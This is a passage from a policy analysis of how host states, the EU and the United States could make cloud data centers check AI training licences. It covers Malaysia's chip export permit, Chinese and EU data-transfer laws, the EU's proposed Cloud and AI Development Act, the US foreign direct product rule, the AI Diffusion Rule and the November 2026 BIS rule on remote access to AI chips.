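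An operating licence would suit the purpose better, because the state can amend, suspend or revoke it. China has kept foreign firms from holding the licence needed to run a cloud, so two Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate Amazon's regions there. A milder law could let the foreign firm run the site but require it to confirm a customer's AI licence before assigning that customer more than a set number of chips. The firm would also have to keep usage records in the country and let inspectors test the system.

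A licensing law could adopt the enforcement powers in the Commission's proposal almost unchanged, although the proposal has a different purpose. It would let national authorities enforce its rules on cloud providers by demanding information, inspecting business premises, copying or seizing records, questioning staff and imposing fines.

### What officials can learn from the building

Suppose a developer needs a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of its rated speed. A run of that size would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. With servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts.

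A grid company would notice a new load of that size, although newer chips would need less power for the same run. It could not tell from the meter who had rented the chips, or whether they were being used to train one model or to answer questions for thousands of customers. An inspector looking at the racks would learn little more. Some recent accelerators can shield a customer's code and data even from the operator.

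The host therefore needs the operator's records of how many chips each account used and for how long. If the control plane is abroad, those records may be abroad too. The licence should require the subsidiary to keep a current copy in the host state, in a form that local officials can read.

A German case shows why the host state should explicitly require cloud firms to check for licences instead of relying on ordinary criminal law. In September 2019, police raided the "CyberBunker", a data center in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach whose customers included illegal online markets. A court in Trier convicted the operators in 2021 of forming a criminal organisation. But it acquitted them of aiding their customers' roughly 250,000 offences, because the prosecution could not prove that they knew of the specific crimes. A cloud firm could make the same defence if a customer trained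 an unlicensed model, but a duty to check would make the firm liable for failing to do so.

Seizing the machines would stop the run, but it could also harm the host. The host's officials might be unable to use the chips without the foreign firm's management software, and the chip supplier might refuse repairs, updates and further deliveries. A government that wants more data centers will also hesitate to show investors that it is willing to seize them.

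Even a mild rule could drive away some business. During Singapore's pause on new data centers, developers built across the border in Johor. AI customers can move much faster, since they can rent chips in another country without building anything. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-center capacity in five to seven years, and a government that was the only one in the EU checking licences would worry about losing its share. The loss would be smaller if the duty covered only the largest training runs, because very few customers could afford one.

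### Malaysia's permit for American AI chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to move American AI chips out of or through the country. The trade ministry (MITI)'s statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) based the rule on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before they ship certain goods that are not on the country's list of controlled items.

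The power was written for a narrower purpose. According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the directive aims to restrict chips that may be used in activities related to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* adds that it responded to concern that traders were using Malaysia to get around US export controls. The ministry announced that all exports of such chips would need a permit, but section 12 depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to suspect, so there was some doubt about which exports the rule covered. Malaysia has since notified the World Trade Organization of the requirement. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists it as non-automatic licensing, so officials can refuse an application.

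The permit covers the export of chips but not their use inside Malaysia. Oh Ei Sun of the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia told Bernama, the national news agency, that it would not affect local data centers because it did not apply to chips imported for domestic use. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, requiring a permit to export them would have made no difference.

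To check AI licences, Malaysia would also need a rule on who may use many chips at once. The permit would still help, because an operator could not avoid that rule by quietly shipping its servers to another country. Malaysia's example also shows that a host state may be willing to adopt a control that a foreign government wants. The host state's officials then enforce the control under their own law, which avoids most of the objections to an order from a foreign headquarters.

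### Three kinds of data law

A licence check produces records that another state may want to see. Whether those records can leave the host state depends on three kinds of law that people often group together as "data localization".

A storage rule requires a company to keep data in the country. In April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, told payment companies to store all their Indian payment data only in India, except for the foreign part of a cross-border payment. It later explained that they could process a payment abroad if they brought the data back and deleted the foreign copy within a day. In July 2021, it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because the company had broken the rule, and it lifted the ban 11 months later. The rule doesn't apply to cloud firms' records of computing use. If India extended it to those records, an American parent company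 could not keep records of its Indian customers' training runs in a central archive outside India.

A transfer rule lets data leave the country or bloc if the company meets certain conditions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to send personal data to a country whose protections the European Commission has found adequate, or to send it elsewhere under approved contract terms. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires a security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract for many transfers. The Chinese authorities must also assess exports of "important data", which includes information whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

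The third kind of law restricts giving data to foreign authorities. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. In serious cases, a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban for personal information. In 2026, China added a wider decree against foreign jurisdiction.

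These bans would not cover every step of a licence check. If a Chinese subsidiary sent a usage report to its foreign parent for billing, the transfer rules would apply, but Article 36 would not apply directly because the parent is a company, not an agency. If the parent's government had ordered the report, the Chinese authorities might well treat the parent as a go-between. It is also unclear whether an AI licensing office would count as a law-enforcement agency, but few subsidiaries would want to take the legal risk of assuming it does not.

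The EU's equivalent is weaker. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or official order to hand over personal data has legal effect only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. But a company can still disclose the data if it has a lawful reason and meets one of the regulation's other grounds for sending it abroad. Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law.

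The records from a licence check fall under these laws in different ways:

| Record | China | European Union | What could go abroad instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Article 36 covers the company's details; Article 41 covers named owners and staff | The GDPR covers named people but not the company itself | Whether the customer is the holder of the licence |
| Computing used | Article 36, even though it is not personal | Mainly the Data Act | Whether the run is within the licensed size |
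| Logs of logins and jobs | Both articles, where logs identify people | The GDPR for logins and internet addresses; the Data Act for much of the rest | A local auditor's finding that the records are complete |
| Model details and test results | Article 36; perhaps also an export assessment, if officials class them as important data | The Data Act, along with laws on trade secrets | Whether the model passed a test in the host state |

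### A check that sends only yes or no abroad

Sending the licence list to the data center and keeping the customer's records there would avoid most of these conflicts. The licensing authority would publish a digitally signed list of each licence's number, holder, maximum run size and expiry date. Staff in the host state would check the customer's identity documents against the list. Local software would multiply the number of chips requested by their speed and the length of the booking, and compare the result with the licensed maximum. It would release the chips only if both checks succeeded, and the firm would send abroad the licence number and whether the checks had succeeded.

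This would work well for checking the validity of a licence and the size of a single run, but poorly against a developer who split a run between countries. Suppose an unlicensed customer did 60% of a training run in Germany and 40% in Malaysia, with each part below the threshold. Both data centers would correctly report that their part needed no licence. To catch this, someone would have to compare customers' identities across borders. Replacing names with codes would not add much secrecy, because anyone with a list of AI companies could work out the codes and look for matches.

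A check on a model's capabilities would also be harder to carry out entirely within the host state. The host would need its own testers, and the foreign regulator would have to trust their answer, as it would any yes-or-no answer it could not verify. The two governments could let foreign auditors inspect a random sample of the records inside the host state, without taking copies home.

China has accepted a similar arrangement under pressure. For years it kept American inspectors away from the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In December 2020, the United States passed a law threatening to delist those companies, and in August 2022 the two countries agreed on inspections. More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the files. Article 36 also allows for official approval, so China could permit licence audits if it saw an advantage. Even the yes-or-no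 answer might need its approval, since the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information.

### Europe's plan to use public contracts

A host state can also influence cloud firms as a customer. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would set conditions for selling cloud services to public bodies. The Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) divide these conditions into four "Union assurance levels".

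At level 1, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customer data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a law, so this condition could exclude Chinese firms even from the lowest level. Providers assess themselves at level 1 but need an independent audit for higher levels.

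Level 2 matters most for a licence-check duty. It remains open to foreign-controlled firms, but the staff who work on the service must be in the EU. The firms must prevent foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service. They must also show that their owner's control does not oblige them to comply with foreign sanctions, embargoes "or any equivalent legal or administrative measures". An American order to refuse unlicensed AI work would probably count as an equivalent measure. A provider that obeyed it in its service for European ministries could lose its level 2 status.

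The clause exempts measures that are legitimate under EU or national law. If the EU joined the licensing agreement and adopted the same check, an American-owned provider could carry it out without breaching level 2. If the EU did not join, the provider would have to choose between its public contracts and its parent's legal duty. The records would be a separate problem because the annexes treat logs of who used a service, and when, as data derived from it, and level 2 forbids sending data generated by using the service outside the EU "in any case".

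Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, and staff who are EU citizens. The Commission could exempt providers from a particular country, but only if that country met six conditions. These include an EU finding that its data protection is adequate and a market open to European cloud services. The country must also have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service or enforce foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. The United States would struggle to meet this condition, since its Cuba and Iran sanctions cover American-owned companies abroad. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) reports doubts that the large American firms could pass a level 3 audit, given the CLOUD Act.

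Level 4 has no exception for friendly countries and bars foreign companies from effective control over the service's software. The annexes exclude hardware, which weakens an argument, reported by FleishmanHillard, that no provider could reach level 4 without full control of the chips. But AI accelerators run on their makers' software, so a service using Nvidia chips might still fail to qualify.

One condition would limit the EU's own power over cloud firms headquartered there. From level 2 upwards, a European provider with a subsidiary outside the EU must keep the two legally, technically and organisationally separate. The rule is meant to stop a foreign government from reaching European data through the subsidiary, but it would also make it harder for the parent to check licences at the subsidiary's data centers. The immediate loss would be small because European firms run so few AI regions.

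The act would require all public bodies to use at least a level 1 service, and those whose work helps to preserve public order to use level 2, 3 or 4. It would exempt them where no suitable service exists or the cost would be disproportionate. William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* puts about a fifth of public-sector work at level 2, and ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, cites a Commission estimate that only about 10% of public-sector uses would need the highest levels. A private developer renting chips in Frankfurt would not have to use an approved service.

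The effects could still spread to private customers. William Fry expects that an American provider may have to separate its European operations significantly to meet level 2. Once the provider had built a separate control plane, it could sell the same service to AI developers. Its parent might then have no practical way to stop an unlicensed run, even though the act does not apply to those developers.

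The EU could instead use the act to support licence checks. The Commission could amend the criteria for each level by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must review them at least every 18 months. A licence-check criterion at level 1 would cover every provider that wanted public contracts. But the act concerns European control of cloud services, so adding AI safety by delegated act would risk a legal challenge. It would be safer for Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, to write a licence-check duty into the act itself.

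They still have time to do so, because the European Commission's proposal is going through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. Parliament had a draft report by November 2026. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* describes a debate over extending mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services. The Commission's version only invites these companies to assess their own risks, though the Commission could later require an assessment and protective measures.

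### The arguments over the act

Supporters think Europe depends too heavily on firms that another government can command. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the Commission. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court. Even so, the episode made it easier to imagine a European ministry losing its cloud service because of a US government decision.

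There is also an industrial argument. Members of the European Parliament told Euronews that the act should help European technology companies grow and compete globally (*EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers*, 2026). Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators, welcomes the use of public demand to support European providers but wants the requirements to be proportionate. Some of its members would compete for the contracts, so they have a commercial interest.

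Opponents, most of them from outside the EU, regard the European Commission's proposal as discriminatory. ICLE argues that the most important cloud and AI services can't realistically be fully insulated from foreign law and suppliers. It also expects the proposed act to push more work towards the highest levels than the Commission intends. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* calls ownership and jurisdiction blunt tests that may not reduce the risk.

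Other critics find the act too weak. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude that the act will probably preserve the status quo. They object to the public-order threshold, which public work must meet before the stricter levels apply. They also think the proposal treats dependence on foreign firms as an information security problem, although its stated aim is sovereignty.

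Ownership is a better test for AI licensing than CMS acknowledges, because a technical audit can establish who holds the passwords today, but the owner can change the managers and the system next year. Critics who call the act too weak are probably right about its direct effect, since the largest training runs are private. The act would influence licensing mainly through the separate services that American firms build to qualify.

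### Whether a sovereign-cloud subsidiary escapes its parent

The Commission concludes in the preamble to its proposal that foreign laws can still reach the "sovereign" versions of cloud services. This is right about wholly owned subsidiaries, at least as a matter of law. Amazon, for example, runs its European Sovereign Cloud through German limited companies with local managers, but German law requires the managers of such companies to follow the owner's lawful instructions.

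Enforcing an order would be slower if only staff in Germany could assign the chips. Amazon would have to instruct the German managers to refuse the customer, and dismiss them if they disobeyed. The managers could resist if EU law made the instruction illegal. A blocking statute would make obedience an offence, but Level 2 would only make it a reason to lose public contracts.

A locally owned company comes closer to escaping the reach of American law. The French defence and technology group Thales controls S3NS, which sells a cloud service built on Google's software. Google holds only a minority stake. S3NS meets the French security standard SecNumCloud, which limits non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% combined. It would therefore fall outside the ownership test in the Iran sanctions, unless an American regulator could show that the software contract gave Google control.

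The United States could still order Google to stop supplying updates and support, which would gradually make the service less secure and harder to run. But this is a poor substitute for a licence check, because it would harm every S3NS customer without identifying which of them was training a large model. If France wanted S3NS to refuse unlicensed runs, it would have to impose that duty itself.

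## How US law follows chips abroad: the foreign direct product rule

The United States can try to use the chips in an overseas data center to control what happens there, even when the operator has no American parent or the host state will not want to check AI licences. It applies its export law to most advanced AI chips wherever they are, which lets it regulate Malaysian, Emirati and French operators as well as American subsidiaries. Other governments have disputed this power for decades, because the goods often come from a foreign factory and belong to a foreign company.

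### When a chip falls under US export law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the ways an item can come under them. The EAR cover anything inside the United States, including goods in transit. They also cover American-made goods anywhere in the world, so a server built in Texas is still covered after several resales in Europe. A foreign-made product generally comes under the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran or Cuba. For some products, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

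These tests could miss most AI accelerators. If an American company designs a chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it, the chip may contain almost no American parts. The American contribution is the design and some of the factory's machines. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers such chips based on how they are made.

A chip can fall under the EAR without needing an export licence, which is BIS's permission to send an item to a particular place or buyer and is separate from an AI licence. For example, an accelerator that is under the EAR ordinarily needs no export licence to go to Germany, but now needs one to go to a Malaysian company.

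### The two tests, and a chip that goes to Malaysia

The FDPR is a family of rules, each with a test for the product and a test for its destination or recipient. Section 734.9(h) of the EAR covers advanced AI chips. A chip passes the product test if it is on BIS's list of advanced chips and is the "direct product" of specified technology or software that is itself under the EAR. A listed chip also passes if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Testing machines count as major equipment if they are essential to production.

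The second test is now very easy to meet, because section 734.9(h) applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the chip is going to "any location worldwide".

Suppose an American company designs an accelerator, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and a Malaysian cloud operator buys 10,000 of them for a data center in Johor. The chips would probably pass the product test on both grounds, because TSMC works from an American design and uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. All 10,000 would therefore be under the EAR before they leave Taiwan. After that, it matters whether someone reexports a chip (moves it between foreign countries) or makes an in-country transfer (changes its user or use within one country).

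| What happens to the chips | How the EAR treat it |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships them from Taiwan to Johor | Reexport |
| The operator moves them from its warehouse to the data center it bought them for | Neither, because the user and the use stay the same |
| The operator sells them to another company in Malaysia | In-country transfer to a new user |
| The operator keeps them but puts them to a different end use | In-country transfer to a new use |
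| The operator ships them to Indonesia | Reexport, which also needs Malaysia's own permit |
| The operator rents them over the internet to a foreign customer | Traditionally neither |

The warehouse example comes from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which applies it to chipmaking machines. The last row reflects BIS's 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In November 2026, BIS narrowed data centers' freedom to supply computing power if they serve Chinese companies.

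### From Huawei to the whole world

The first version of the rule dates from 1959. The modern version covers foreign products made from sensitive American technology if they are going to certain countries, such as China and Russia. It applies only to technology for which the foreign recipient normally has to give a written assurance that it won't send the technology or its products to those countries. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS added two versions in 2013 for military and space items that it had taken over from a stricter set of arms-export rules.

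BIS greatly strengthened the rule in 2020. A year earlier, it had put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face extra export restrictions. But TSMC could still make chips to Huawei's designs in Taiwan. In May 2020, BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs on American equipment. Huawei could still have bought other companies' chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to almost any chip made abroad on American equipment if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% the next year, partly because it could no longer get the chips for its best phones.

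The American hard-drive maker Seagate kept selling to Huawei. It thought its foreign-made drives were outside the rule, but BIS disagreed, because earlier stages of Seagate's manufacturing had used equipment covered by the rule. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $300 million over sales of more than 7.4 million drives.

In October 2022, BIS wrote the version of the rule that covers advanced AI chips, at first to keep them out of China. A year later, it extended the export-licence requirement to other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) and to two other country groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

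The December 2024 additions brought some foreign chipmaking machines under the EAR just because they contained a chip made with American tools. BIS had found such tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume any chip had been made with at least one. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, so the presumption would cover nearly any machine on BIS's list that was going to a restricted buyer.

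By April 2026 the EAR had 13 versions of the FDPR. BIS gave the AI-chip version worldwide scope in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of the rest of the rule.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, was the most detailed plan the United States has produced for governing cloud firms' overseas data centers. It would have required an export licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, but exempted buyers and operators that met its conditions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that this design gave BIS leverage. To get an exemption, an operator would have had to track its chips around the world and report on them regularly.

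The rule divided countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 allies, which could buy as many chips as they wanted. The third contained Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, including China. Every other country was in the second tier and faced a national quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the quota equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government.

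Large cloud firms could avoid the quotas by becoming authorised operators. A firm headquartered in a first-tier country could apply for "universal" status, a single permission to build in most of the world. Its chips would not count against the host country's quota. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it could put no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American firms also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

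For an American firm with the equivalent of a million H100s, this meant at least 500,000 at home, at most 250,000 in the second tier and at most 70,000 in Malaysia. So the firm could have installed more chips in Malaysia than the basic quota allowed all the country's ordinary buyers combined. Operators from second-tier countries could apply for "national" status, with a cap equivalent to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

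The owner of the chips had to apply, even if another company owned the building. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the security conditions, which covered the applicant's ownership, staff, suppliers and defences against hackers. The applicant's data centers also had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

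One condition came close to an AI licence. An authorised firm needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models outside first-tier countries, or to rent out computing power to train them for a customer headquartered outside those countries. The condition, as published by BIS, also bound the firm's parent and subsidiaries. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The rule also added a version of the FDPR for these weights. It treated a data center full of controlled chips as a factory and the trained model as its product, so a model trained in Johor could have come under US export law even if no American had worked on it.

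Rhodium Group thought the caps and ratios sometimes defied market logic and could soon be out of date. It also objected that the tiers split the EU's single market by putting France and Germany in the first tier and Poland and Portugal in the second. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* treated the tiers as an admission that the United States could not police every data center. It argued that limiting the total supply would leave fewer spare chips for smugglers to send to China.

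BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, it told its officials to ignore the requirements and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rule is still a useful draft of how a chip-supplier state could regulate the location, security and use of a cloud firm's foreign machines, but it provides no evidence that operators would have complied or that BIS could have caught violators.

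### Whether conditions can travel with a chip

Defenders of the FDPR say that a buyer accepts the conditions along with the technology. No one has to use American designs or machines, and a company that does knows that US law limits what it may do with the results. The oldest version of the rule fits this argument well, because the foreign recipient normally has to give a written promise. A government is also generally free to decide whom its own companies supply. When the United States punishes a foreign factory by cutting off American tools and spare parts, it acts on its own territory and restricts its own exporters.

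The European Community answered this argument in 1982, during the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. It said goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law let a state regulate people abroad because they had its goods. It also objected to the United States using private contracts to extend its jurisdiction. A company may promise its supplier not to resell a machine, but that promise cannot waive its government's authority over what happens in that country.

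The consent argument has become weaker as the rule has grown. An operator agrees to specific terms when it signs an export-licence application, but a company that later buys the same chips second-hand may have signed nothing. The December 2024 additions weaken the argument further, since a manufacturer can come under the EAR because a component supplier used an American machine. Consent also means less when buyers have few alternatives, and American companies design nearly all the accelerators in the large public clouds.

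The United States has a strong legal case for refusing to supply an operator that won't check AI licences. Its case for fining a foreign operator for what it did at home with chips it already owned would be much weaker, unless the operator had accepted a condition or the computing run seriously threatened American security. The export licence itself should therefore include the duty to check AI licences, and the operator should sign it.

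Signing would not protect the operator from its own government. Under the EAR, a company must obey both US export law and foreign law, and must deal with any conflict between them itself.

### China's rare-earth rules

China has criticised this kind of control for years, but in October 2025 it announced its own version. China processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking. The new rules would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between two foreign countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The company would also need a licence if the goods were made with certain Chinese rare-earth technology, a test very similar to the FDPR's. China's commerce ministry planned to review applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with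 potential military uses.

President Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. After he met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the rules until 10 November 2026. The provisions on foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect. Keeping the rules out of force beyond that date required a new decision.

The episode weakens both countries' legal positions. China can hardly argue that a country's conditions never apply to its goods once they are abroad, and the United States objected to a method it had used for decades. The episode also shows that a data center could have more than one chip-supplier state. The hard drives and cooling fans in an AI server often contain rare-earth magnets, so China could attach its own conditions to a machine built around American accelerators.

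### What the rule could do for an AI licence

BIS could require a cloud operator to check AI licences as a condition of receiving chips. It has already attached similar conditions to sales. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China, but the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Checking for an AI licence would be a modest addition to that screening.

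The condition could bind operators of any nationality. OVHcloud, for example, has no American parent but rents out Nvidia chips in France. If it refused to check AI licences, BIS could block it from buying the next generation of accelerators, which it needs to keep its customers. BIS would first have to require an export licence for chips going to France, and the French government would probably object.

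BIS could soften that objection by exempting countries that do the checking themselves. The December 2024 additions already include a similar exemption for some chipmaking machines. A company can ship them without an American licence from a country with equivalent controls, provided its ultimate parent is not in China or another Group D:5 country. Likewise, if a host state joined the licensing agreement and required its data centers to check licences, BIS could drop its own requirement there.

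Chips already in place are harder to control. The EAR apply mainly when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item, and none of these happens when a chip stays with the same user for the same purpose. BIS could argue that starting an unlicensed training run changes the chip's end use and so counts as an in-country transfer. That argument would be plausible if the operator had bought the chips to run a hospital's software, but less so if it had always rented them out for AI training.

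BIS would also have to find out about the run. Its officers can inspect goods abroad, but under BIS regulations they must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice, they need that country's permission to enter the building.

The problem would shrink as operators bought new chips. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, chips installed before the rule would make up at most a quarter of the total after two years. But a single data center using those older chips could still be big enough for a training run that needed an AI licence.

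Software might give BIS some power over these older machines. In December 2024, BIS specified that a software key falls under the same controls as the hardware it unlocks. If BIS starts to require an export licence for a chip after its sale, the supplier also needs a licence to provide later keys. BIS would therefore keep some control over a chip that needed a new key each year to keep working. Most current accelerators run without such keys, though operators depend on the manufacturers for updates and repairs.

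The rule would not cover chips made without American technology. Few advanced chips are made that way today, and many Chinese-made ones come from factories that use American tools. But the United States can do little to enforce the rule against a maker and a buyer it has already cut off. Each new condition also gives manufacturers another reason to replace American equipment, and developers without AI licences might well be the first to buy the resulting chips.

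Changes in US policy are a more immediate weakness. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule about four months after issuing it. In September 2025, it extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but six weeks later, as part of the truce with China, it suspended the change until November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A cloud operator would hesitate to build an expensive licence-check system for a condition that might disappear in the next trade deal. Congress could make the condition more durable by writing it into law, but BIS would still decide which export licences to grant and how hard to look for violations.

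## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. BIS had allowed this since January 2009, when it issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, a position it reaffirmed in 2014. In BIS's view, an export required something to cross a border, such as hardware, code or controlled technology. When a customer in Shanghai rents chips in Johor, the chips stay in Malaysia and the customer receives only results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS treated software in much the same way and did not count foreigners' remote use of an American program as an export, provided they could not download it.

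BIS gave both opinions before anyone trained AI models on tens of thousands of chips. The opinions mattered much more once BIS restricted the chips themselves. Since November 2023, BIS has required an export licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, even if the company operates elsewhere. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026, after companies became unsure whether the requirement still applied. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed an export licence to buy 1,000 chips for a data center in Johor, but it could rent 1,000 from a neighbouring Malaysian operator without one.

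The new rule requires many foreign data centers to get BIS's permission before serving such customers. It is the closest existing law to a licence-check duty imposed from abroad, because a government outside the host state decides whether an operator may accept a customer.

### From a bill in Congress to a rule

Congress had been working to close the same gap. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR, so that BIS could control foreigners' remote use of listed items as well as exports. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee and does not appear to have voted on it since.

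The Trump administration went ahead without the bill. BIS announced its rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and public comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment but must obey the rule in the meantime.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a rule issued this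 way. BIS officials will now have to interpret a complicated text that other people drafted.

The rule requires an export licence for chips going to a data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to certain customers. It formally keeps the 2009 position that renting out computing power is not an export, so the drafters avoided the need for a new statute.

This approach seems to leave out data centers inside the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so a Chinese developer could apparently still rent it. A statute that covered remote access directly could apply to data centers in both Virginia and Johor.

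### When a data center needs an export licence

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Suppose a Malaysian operator wants to rent accelerators in a Johor data center to a Chinese AI developer. Whoever supplies the accelerators needs an export licence if they know the data center will give such customers more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. BIS and other US agencies review each application case by case.

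According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the advanced accelerators on BIS's list, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use, when it is sold separately. The supplier cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign server, because the EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

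"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately ignores the evidence. A server supplier that has seen its buyer advertise a large Chinese tenant could not claim ignorance just because the tenant's name was missing from the order.

BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), this investigation covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country, but an export licence is required only if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

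The parent test can produce odd results. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. A Swedish data center that rented Volvo 800 Nvidia H100s to develop driver-assistance software would probably need BIS's permission, while one that rented them to an independent Swedish AI company would not. A developer can also move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did from China to Singapore in 2025. BIS would have to decide whether such a company had really left China.

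An operator cannot avoid the test by selling through a middleman, because the control covers computing power that customers receive indirectly or that someone else uses on their behalf. If a Singaporean reseller rents the Johor chips and passes them on to a Chinese developer, the operator still has to count them. But it may have trouble finding out who the reseller's customers are.

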